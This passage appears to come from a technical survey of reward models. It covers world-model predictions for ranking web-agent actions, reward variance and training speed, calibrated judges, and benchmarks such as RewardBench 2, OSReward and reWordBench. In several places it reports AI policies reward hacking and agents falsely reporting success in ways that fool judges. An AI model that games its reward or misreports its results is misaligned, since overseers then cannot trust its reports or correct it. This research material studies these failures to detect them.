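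The evidence that matching produces better predictions than a full page is less consistent. Most of the trained ranker's average gain comes from Mind2Web, one of the benchmark's four parts, where it scored 89.4 percent with matching and 73.2 percent with full pages. On the other three parts, matching led by an average of only 1.4 points, and on WorkArena it scored lower than full pages (62.3 against 64.3 percent). On the WebArena part, the untrained 7B ranker did better with full pages (55.2 against 51.2 percent), even though the matching data came from WebArena's websites. The 3B ranker scored the same there with both kinds of prediction.

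Full-page predictions sometimes reduced accuracy. When the untrained rankers had to compare the preferred action with just one rejected action, full-page predictions lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 77.6 to 75.6 percent and the 3B model's from 69.3 to 68.4 percent. Predictions from a model trained by matching raised the accuracy of both rankers and were much shorter, averaging 92 tokens compared with 413 for the full-page predictions.

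Two features of the design limit what the ranking test can show. WebWorld differs from the new model in both training data and objective, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the full-page model they had trained on the same data. The scores without predictions also come from an earlier paper, which introduced a ranker called WebArbiter. Without predicted pages, WebArbiter's own 7B version scored 74.6 percent, slightly above the best result in the table. It reasons in writing about the actions before choosing, and its training was more elaborate. A ranker may therefore be able to infer enough of the consequences without predicted pages. Nobody has yet reported results for WebArbiter with them.

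In the third test, GPT-4o attempted the 165 whole tasks in WebArena-Lite. It completed 13.9 percent when it proposed one action at a time. When it proposed five and ranked them, it completed 21.8 percent without predictions and 28.5 percent with predictions trained by matching. Predictions therefore added 11 completed tasks, few enough that chance could explain some of the difference. The test had no full-page condition, so it is evidence for predicting consequences but not for one kind of prediction over another.

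A description can also match the right page through a detail that has nothing to do with the user's goal, a problem the tests do not cover. If one button saves a basket and another places the order, "a green banner will appear" might be enough for the judge to identify the right page, but it would not show the ranker whether the user is about to spend money. The ranking results suggest that the descriptions usually include what matters, but the training reward does not require it.

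### How much preference labels teach about the world

The web world model learned what actions lead to from observed results. Preference data might teach this too, since people's choices depend partly on what actions lead to. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tested how much of this a model can learn from comparisons alone.

They kept the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced the reward with the log-probability that a world model $\hat T$ gives to a sequence of events:

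$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The evaluator says which of two imagined sequences is more realistic, and training makes that sequence more probable under the world model. The researchers used a program instead of people as the evaluator. The program knew the true result and always preferred the closer prediction. They compared world models trained on a million of the program's preference labels with models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The table shows prediction error, so lower is better.

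| Environment | 1,000 observed transitions | 1,000,000 preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 5 × 5 | 0.662 | 0.011 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 2048 (merging numbered tiles) | 1.206 | 1.202 |

In Sokoban and 2048, a million labels did about as well as a thousand transitions. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the million labels did far better, so a thousand labels per transition is only a rough ratio. Still, one transition clearly gives a model more information than one label. An observed move in the puzzle shows where every tile ends up, while a label only records which of two guesses was closer, which adds almost nothing if the model already predicts that move well.

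Labels help more when they correct a world model that is already mostly right. The RENEW method collects comparisons where several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in the 10 × 10 maze from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while labels on randomly chosen transitions raised it to 93.2 percent. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen transitions made the model worse, apparently because they overwrote correct predictions, but the same number of labels chosen by RENEW improved it.

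A reward model will probably learn even less about how the world works from ordinary preference data, because evaluators say which behaviour is better, not which is more realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two imagined routes through a maze, one taking seven steps and the other taking three by passing through a wall. Someone judging task success may prefer the shorter route and so reinforce the world model's error. Preference labels can carry information about consequences, but a reward model that needs much of it will have to get it from pretraining or observed results.

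### From a wrong prediction to a wrong ranking

Suppose action A reaches the goal 60 percent of the time and action B 50 percent. A world model that overestimates both by ten points still ranks them correctly. A model that overestimates only B, by 15 points, ranks B first. Errors shared by both actions cancel out, as they do with an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. The ranking reverses when the model overestimates the worse action, relative to the better one, by more than the true gap. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that some bad action has a large enough error to be ranked first.

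*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model always reverses the order of some pair of policies if the set of policies includes all small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities. The only exceptions are world models that rank all the policies exactly in their true order or give them all the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. A world model can avoid reversals on a finite set, but the paper shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite set do not guarantee a safe world model.

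The theorem says nothing about how large the reversals are, and a small one may not matter. The paper therefore asks how far ahead one can plan before a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ becomes possible, meaning that the world model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any action. The answer, in steps, is

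$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where a discount of $\gamma$ counts as planning $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For $\varepsilon=1$ and an error of 1 percent, the limit is 11 steps. An error of 0.01 percent raises it to 101. Planning roughly ten times as far thus takes a model about a hundred times as accurate.

This also qualifies the argument for hindsight simulation. A chatbot cannot raise its score by using persuasive language to make the simulator's forecast more favourable. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will satisfy its buyers, the chatbot can still learn to recommend that product.

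*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such reversals occur in simulated robot tasks. For each starting position, the researchers took an existing sequence of movements and four alternatives, none longer than 0.4 seconds. A world model generated a video of what each sequence would do, and a reward model scored the videos. The researchers also ran every sequence in the simulator to compare its score with its true quality, which they calculated from progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety.

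They trained three reward models that differed only in whether they received a video and of what kind:

| Input to the reward model | Picked the best of five | Average true quality of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| First image, instruction and movements | 30.0% | 0.453 |
| The same, with imagined video | 33.1% | 0.460 |
| The same, with video of the real run | 50.5% | 0.474 |

Imagined video improved the reward model's ability to pick the best sequence, but only about 15 percent as much as real video did. Even when the model could watch the actual run, it missed the best sequence about half the time, so some of its errors came from misjudging what it saw rather than from poor prediction.

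Across 384 starting positions, the reward model that used imagined video scored an alternative higher than the existing sequence 310 times. In 219 of those cases, the alternative was worse. Average quality still rose from 0.444 to 0.460 because the improvements were larger than the losses.

Kong and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise when the reward model was likely to be overestimating a sequence. They trained it on cases where they knew both the predicted score and the real result. Among the 62 preferred alternatives that the network rated riskiest, 14 were severe overestimates, compared with one among the 62 it rated safest. The researchers accepted an alternative only if its predicted lead was large enough and its risk low enough. That cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were still worse than the original.

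The audit improved training. A policy that imitated the original sequences succeeded on 73.3 percent of tasks. Using every alternative that the reward model preferred raised this to 74.2 percent, and using only those that passed both checks raised it to 76.3 percent. One of the four groups of tasks got slightly worse. The auditor must learn from real runs, so a developer using this approach needs less real experience but still needs some.

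A prediction can also leave out the part of the result that matters. In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ranked a robot's possible movements by how close the predicted result came to an image of the finished task. Training on these rankings lowered success at moving one object near another from 78.7 to 73.9 percent. The robot also had to avoid obstacles, and the researchers suspect that the goal-image score did not reward this. Comparing the prediction with an image from a few moments ahead raised success to 81.8 percent. Combining the goal-image score with a penalty for departing from a known good movement raised it to 88.0 percent, but the penalty alone, with no world model, achieved 86.0 percent.

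Even perfect predictions don't guarantee a better choice. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most of the models did worse on average with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 models were an exception. The agents were often bad at choosing when to run a simulation or at interpreting the result. In the web experiments, by contrast, the ranker received a prediction for every candidate and only had to choose between them, which may partly explain why predictions helped there.

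### Why the rival actions decide how much to predict

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a world model may safely get wrong. Planning uses a model to calculate averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\right],$$

where $v(s')$ is the value of the next state. A model is as good as the real environment if it gives the same averages for every policy and every value function that the planner will use. If a shopping agent cares only whether the site has placed an order, its model needs the right probability of that and can get everything else on the page wrong. If the user also cares about delivery charges, some models that were good enough no longer are. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as the planner considers more policies and more value functions,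 until only a perfect model is left.

To rank a few actions, a reward model only needs to predict the consequences that people care about and that differ between those actions, because shared consequences don't affect the ranking. If every television on offer will arrive on Friday, the model can rank them without predicting the delivery date, but if another would arrive next month, the date may decide the choice. Similarly, a robot choosing among movements doesn't need to predict collisions if all of them avoid the obstacle, but it does if one would hit something.

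An agent choosing among five clicks may need only a one-sentence prediction of what each will do. Reinforcement learning requires much more, because the candidates include every behaviour the policy might try, and training favours those whose results the world model overestimates. A model that could rank the original candidates may not be able to rank the ones that training produces. Developers who train a policy on predicted results therefore need to keep checking those predictions against real results, especially for the highest-scoring behaviours.

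## How far apart the scores must be for training

A reward model could rank all behaviours correctly and still train a policy badly. Reinforcement learning moves probability from answers that score below the policy's average to answers that score above it, and the size of each shift depends on how far the score is from that average. If the answers a policy usually gives have almost the same score, training hardly changes the policy.

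### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the statistical variance of the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-V)^2\right]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

Here $V$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. The variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. An answer that the policy almost never gives adds almost nothing, however extreme its score. The same reward model can therefore produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

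The effect on training is easiest to see in a very simple policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. Raising an answer's logit makes the answer more likely. The slope of the average score with respect to the logit of $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V).$$

If the common answers all score close to $V$, the second factor is small for them, and the first factor is small for rare answers. Every slope is then close to zero, so training takes tiny steps. In a real language model, the answers share parameters, but the slope still approaches zero as the variance of the scores does.

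A flat start would matter little if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues rule this out by proving that the higher derivatives also vanish when the variance is low. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Their bound is

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\; C\cdot\left(\text{average initial reward variance}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network reacts to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. It is only a minimum, so a high variance does not guarantee fast training. The proof also assumes exact slopes and infinitely small steps, whereas developers estimate slopes from samples.

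### Two answers in the same order

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both models rank the answers in the same order, but the variance of the scores is 0.000025 with the first and 0.25 with the second. The second variance is 10,000 times the first, so the minimum training time is about 21.5 times (the cube root of 10,000) as long with the first model.

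Training can take much longer when the scores are closer together. In a simple policy with one logit per answer, the probability $p$ of the better answer changes at the rate $2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores. Raising $p$ from 50 to 90 percent takes 6.6 units of time with a gap of 1 and 664 units with a gap of 0.01.

If there are only two answers, subtracting 0.5 from the first model's scores and multiplying by 100 fixes the problem completely, because the scores become 0 and 1. Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so comparing the variances of two reward models makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale.

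Adding a third answer that scores 1, but that the policy gives only once in a million samples, hardly changes the variance. If scores must stay between 0 and 1, rescaling can at most turn 0.50, 0.51 and 1 into 0, 0.02 and 1. This shortens the minimum time by a factor of only 1.6, because the gap between the rare answer and the other two takes up nearly the whole range.

A developer could ignore the limit and use scores of 0, 1 and 50. The common answers would then be far enough apart, but this amounts to taking steps 100 times as large and making any KL penalty 100 times weaker. If the rare answer turned up, it would affect the policy about 100 times as strongly as either common answer, which is dangerous if its high score was a mistake. Rescaling also amplifies the noise in slopes estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change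 their results.

Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would separate the common answers and keep the order. Unlike rescaling, though, using them would change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, and getting those wrong can reverse the ranking of two policies by average reward.

### A perfect ranking against a nearly useless one

Razin and colleagues prove that ranking accuracy alone does not determine how quickly training raises the true reward. For any prompt and any starting policy of the simple kind, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by $\gamma$. Another reward model ranks at most a fraction $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, but training with it achieves the same increase in time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^\gamma)$. Here $y^\gamma$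 is some answer good enough to provide the improvement, and $\pi_0(y^\gamma)$ is its starting probability. With 1,000 possible answers, the second model could be wrong about 99.8 percent of pairs.

The inaccurate model works because it gives $y^\gamma$ a much higher score than everything else. It ranks the remaining answers backwards, but training moves directly to $y^\gamma$, so their order doesn't affect training. Nobody could build such a model without already knowing a good answer. The theorem is still useful because its general version covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every accuracy level, some reward models train quickly and others slowly.

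Their main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from other sources. For a sixth, they took the true reward and shrank its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, without changing how answers to any prompt ranked. They normalised each model's scores to the same overall spread, so the variance is roughly the share of that spread between answers to the same prompt.

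| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
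| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the imperfect models. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation means little, because these figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. With a policy of one billion parameters, the correlation was only 0.41 for variance alone but still 0.89 for the average.

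The inaccurate models' advantage was temporary. As training continued, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate models also reached the same true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models of up to eight billion parameters. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. One had the highest score variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. Wide gaps between scores speed up training toward high-scoring behaviour, even when the scores are wrong.

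### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Training can start with high variance in the scores and still get stuck later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answers gain probability during training, and classifies errors in the reward by whether they slow the rise in true reward, barely affect it or speed it up.

One of their examples has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 percent. A mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 percent. The other three are poor, with a true reward of −1 and a probability of 15 percent each. The average reward is 0.

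Suppose training uses the true reward. The slope is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ for the mediocre answer and $0.05\times1=0.05$ for the best one. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises eight times as fast, and the best answer at first becomes less likely. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer 99.9 percent of the time and the best one 0.1 percent, the reward variance is 0.00004, and further progress is very slow.

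Scoring the mediocre answer −1 would be a beneficial error. The average falls to −0.9, and the slopes become 0.095 for the best answer and −0.05 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. This reward model gets only seven of the ten pairs right, because it wrongly ties the mediocre answer with each of the three poor ones. Its initial variance is lower than the true reward's, at 0.19 against 0.82, yet it trains the policy faster. The true reward is slower here because its variance collapses during training, which can't be seen from a measurement at the start.

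Shang and colleagues prove that the extra time can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the best answer starts with probability $p$, the time needed to train on the true reward grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ as $p$ shrinks. With the mediocre answer marked down, the time grows no faster than $p^{-1}$. Because these exponents are close, making the best answer a thousand times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only 1.7. The proof assumes that learning one answer does not directly help with another. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, the policy may find the best one only if the mediocre one keeps its higher score.

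Scoring one of the poor answers −0.5 would be a benign error. The reward model would wrongly rank it above the other two, but its score would still be below average, so training would keep making it less likely. Errors about answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign. However, the proof of this requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so it gives little protection in long training runs. The robot arm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues eventually reached speeds far beyond any in its reward model's data.

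A reward model makes a **harmful error** if it scores a poor answer above the best one, which encourages reward hacking. But an error can also do harm when the best answer still scores highest. Suppose the answer with a 50 percent probability is really worth −1 and the reward model scores it 0.8. The policy then gets stuck as before, but on a worthless answer.

Shang and colleagues found the same problem with partial credit when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial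 credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting difficulty does not determine which reward is better.

### Counting only the errors likely to do harm

This classification suggests a different way of measuring accuracy. Let $r^+$ be the score of the preferred answer, $r^-$ the score of the rejected one, and $\bar V$ the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy. Ordinary accuracy requires $r^-<r^+$. Harm-aware accuracy requires only

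$$r^-<\max\{r^+,\bar V\}.$$

It forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, because training is then unlikely to favour that answer.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using another reward model as the true reward. The table uses their published results to compare the two measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the 13 reward models rank the same by accuracy as by gain in true reward. The loss is the share of the best available gain that a developer would miss by picking the most accurate reward model.

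| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama, 1B | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo, 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improves the correlation for the two Llama models and barely changes it for the other two models. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently improve the correlation.

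One of the reward models shows how much these measures can miss. InternLM2, with 1.8 billion parameters, produced the largest gain of all 13 for OLMo, but with the smaller Llama it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while the best reward model raised it by 0.46. Its harm-aware accuracy for that Llama was 85.0 percent, exactly the same as that of a reward model that raised the true reward by 0.39. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, and that test sets lack many of the relevant prompts and answers. (How well benchmark scores predict training results is a separate question.)

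### Scores that match the chance of being right

When answers are either right or wrong, a score can represent the probability that an answer is right. A judge is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and the same holds for other scores. Developers can also use these probabilities to determine how far apart the scores of two answers should be.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge stays calibrated while the policy changes. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a maths problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged its output over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and fitted two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models. They then froze the judge and used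 it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

For comparison, they used an ordinary judge that took its probabilities from the language model's usual next-token predictions. It had the same base model, prompt and calibration procedure. The calibration error below is the average difference between a judge's scores and the actual share of correct answers, measured on 25,600 of the policy's own answers during training. The last column is the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

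| Reward | Calibration error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | 72.2% |
| Random | n/a | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | n/a | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. Throughout training, its average score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the actual share of correct answers, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 below for the ordinary judge. The policy trained with the calibrated judge was 1.3 points more accurate at the end than the one trained with the ordinary judge, but that difference could be due to chance.

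The advantage was small partly because training compared eight answers to each problem, and in 57 percent of these groups the answers were all correct or all incorrect. Even a perfect judge would find no difference in correctness to reward in such a group.

A calibrated judge also may not separate right answers from wrong ones. If 17 percent of answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.17 is perfectly calibrated, but its reward has zero variance. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did separate right from wrong answers, but less well on hard problems. When they trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17 percent of answers were right. The reward in this run, which also included partial credit for correct early steps, averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. That gap was 0.32, compared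 with 1 for the answer key, so the variance due to correctness was only about a tenth of the answer key's. The policy scored 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent when trained with the answer key, though this difference could be due to chance.

The answer key also has a weakness on hard problems. When all eight answers are wrong, it gives them all zero, so their scores don't vary. Adding the judge's partial credit to the key gave those groups some variance and produced the highest accuracy of the hard-problem runs, 75.7 percent, but the gain over the key alone was too small to be conclusive. All these results come from single runs with one small policy on mathematics.

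### The final policy and the time it takes

Reaching the best policy eventually requires less of a reward model than reaching it quickly. With exact gradients, unlimited time and no KL penalty, a policy with one logit per answer ends up giving the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward model therefore only has to score the best answer highest. It can rank all the others wrongly, and the gaps between scores can be any size. Best-of-N selection also needs the other answers ranked correctly, because the best one may not be among the N candidates.

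To reach that policy in a reasonable time, the reward model must give clearly different scores to the answers that the policy being trained commonly gives, both at the start and as those answers change. It must also not score any common but inferior answer so highly that training gets stuck on it. Developers cannot check either condition from the reward model alone, so they need to measure score variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers and repeat this during training.

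A KL penalty makes the size of the gaps matter even with unlimited time. With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Razin and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$. At that value, if the two equally common answers from the earlier example score 0 and 1, the policy ends up giving the better one almost every time. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, it gives the better one only 55 percent of the time, however long training lasts. Lowering $\beta$ would raise that share but weaken the protection against reward hacking.

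## Testing whether a reward model captures enough

The surest way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how the policy behaves. This is expensive, and a developer may have dozens of candidate reward models, so most tests examine the reward model on its own. These tests differ in how well they predict the behaviour of a policy trained with it.

### Picking the best of two or four

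The easiest test to run is ranking accuracy on comparisons that the reward model has not seen. With two answers per question, guessing scores 50 percent, which leaves little room between a poor model's score and a good one's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right answer among three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. This format is also harder, because the right answer has to beat all three. If a model ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90 percent of the time, it will pick the right answer out of four between 70 and 90 percent of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same questions.

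The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 percent of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and none overlaps with 20 widely used tests of language models. The last column shows the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that has the highest average in the published results.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided which answers were right | Top model |
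|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among solutions, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a set of criteria, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to a slightly different prompt | 98.4% |
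| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers | 81.2% |

The questions about ties also test the gaps between scores. One prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow. A model that scores "red" 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5 ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but it puts a larger gap between the two equally good answers than between "green" and "brown". The benchmark penalises this because training on such scores would push a policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

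Low scores show which knowledge or skill a reward model lacks. A high factuality score is weaker evidence, because a reward model that makes the same factual errors as both judges will still get full marks.

### High scores and the wrong policy

RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. We would expect this, because both tasks require a reward model to find the best of several finished answers.

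Reinforcement learning gave different results. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model and averaged its results on nine tasks. Its average was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched, but deliberately made poor | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
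| Three built from a different language model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

A matched reward model started from the policy itself or from a later version of it, and its training data included prompts like those used in reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the poor models, but the nine decent ones had almost no differences in their results after reinforcement learning for it to predict. Their benchmark scores correlated at 0.71 with their best-of-16 results and at −0.26 with their results after reinforcement learning. The policy that ended at 60.7 was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

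The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did best on the benchmark and at best-of-16 selection, but the one with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so even a small mismatch between reward model and policy can matter. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model or its relatives, but they did not establish that this caused the poor results. They advise copying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's family.

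These results come from one small policy, and the researchers reported its best version from each run, so a reward model that improved the policy and later ruined it would still look good. The narrow range may also reflect a ceiling, since training the policy directly on similar preference data gave 60.3. Even so, ranking accuracy on a general benchmark can rule out bad reward models for reinforcement learning but is a poor guide to the best one. Harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalise errors that training is unlikely to amplify, is one attempt to provide a better guide.

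### Judging what an agent did

Benchmarks for agents apply the same kind of test to longer behaviour. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs in which AI agents used websites, Windows, Ubuntu or Android phones. Three people read each run in full and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then had 27 models judge each run from its last five screens and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

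The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was correct on 89.7 percent of the runs. On 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators, its accuracy fell to 69.7 percent. About 70 percent of those hard runs were failures, so a judge that called every one of them a failure would have done as well.

Evaluators should therefore split overall accuracy into the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it catches. On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 70 percent on both. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8 percent of the successes but caught only 1.5 percent of the failures. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as finished, which made up two-thirds of all errors.

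The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7 percent of verdicts, while varying which screens the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that fails but reports success can fool the judge, much as the robot hand fooled its human evaluators. A majority vote of the three best judges raised accuracy by only about a point, because those judges tended to make the same mistakes.

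Training can reduce this leniency. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 judgements that several strong models had agreed on. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14.1 to 57.6 percent, but the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 97.7 to 66.3 percent.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested whether judges could pick the better of two runs, rather than judge one run alone. Their benchmark has 1,171 pairs of attempts by tool-using agents at the same task. A panel of language models labelled the pairs, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with one another. The best judge averaged 70.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the longest runs, several judges did worse than guessing.

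The judges' recurring errors included favouring agents that called unnecessary tools and overlooking a user's change to the request halfway through. Reward models that output a single score were right on only 49 to 59 percent of pairs about refusing harmful requests, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 51 such pairs. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests reward models on the separate steps of a tool-using agent.

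Agent benchmarks can show when a reward model treats false reports as true. They use recordings of completed runs, so they do not test whether a model can predict the result of an untried action. Predicted-state matching tests this ability.

### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by using incidental differences between its right and wrong answers. In the maths questions of the original RewardBench, every right solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

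That swap is one of 28 changes that the benchmark makes to existing test questions. They fall into three groups:

- **Fixed templates** add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a meaningless phrase, for example.
- **Natural variations** include paraphrases, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Changes for particular subjects** include renaming the variables in a program or adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct one.

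Each change should leave the better answer better. The test measures how much ranking accuracy falls.

All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, and some changes left models less accurate than chance. Among the seven models that output a score, the one that was originally most accurate lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

The researchers also trained their own reward models. One learned from ordinary scored answers. For the other, they paraphrased each answer $y$ as $\tilde y$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

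$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the answer's score in the training data and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes.

| Questions | Ordinary model | Model trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
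| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty somewhat lowered accuracy on the original questions but reduced the losses, even for changes quite unlike paraphrasing. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, or picked answers this way for further training, a language-model judge also preferred the paraphrase-trained model's results, in up to 59 percent of cases.

This kind of test detects reliance on wording or layout if someone thinks to vary it. It can't detect an error that persists through every rewording, so a reward model that prefers the wrong dose of a medicine however the answer is phrased would pass.

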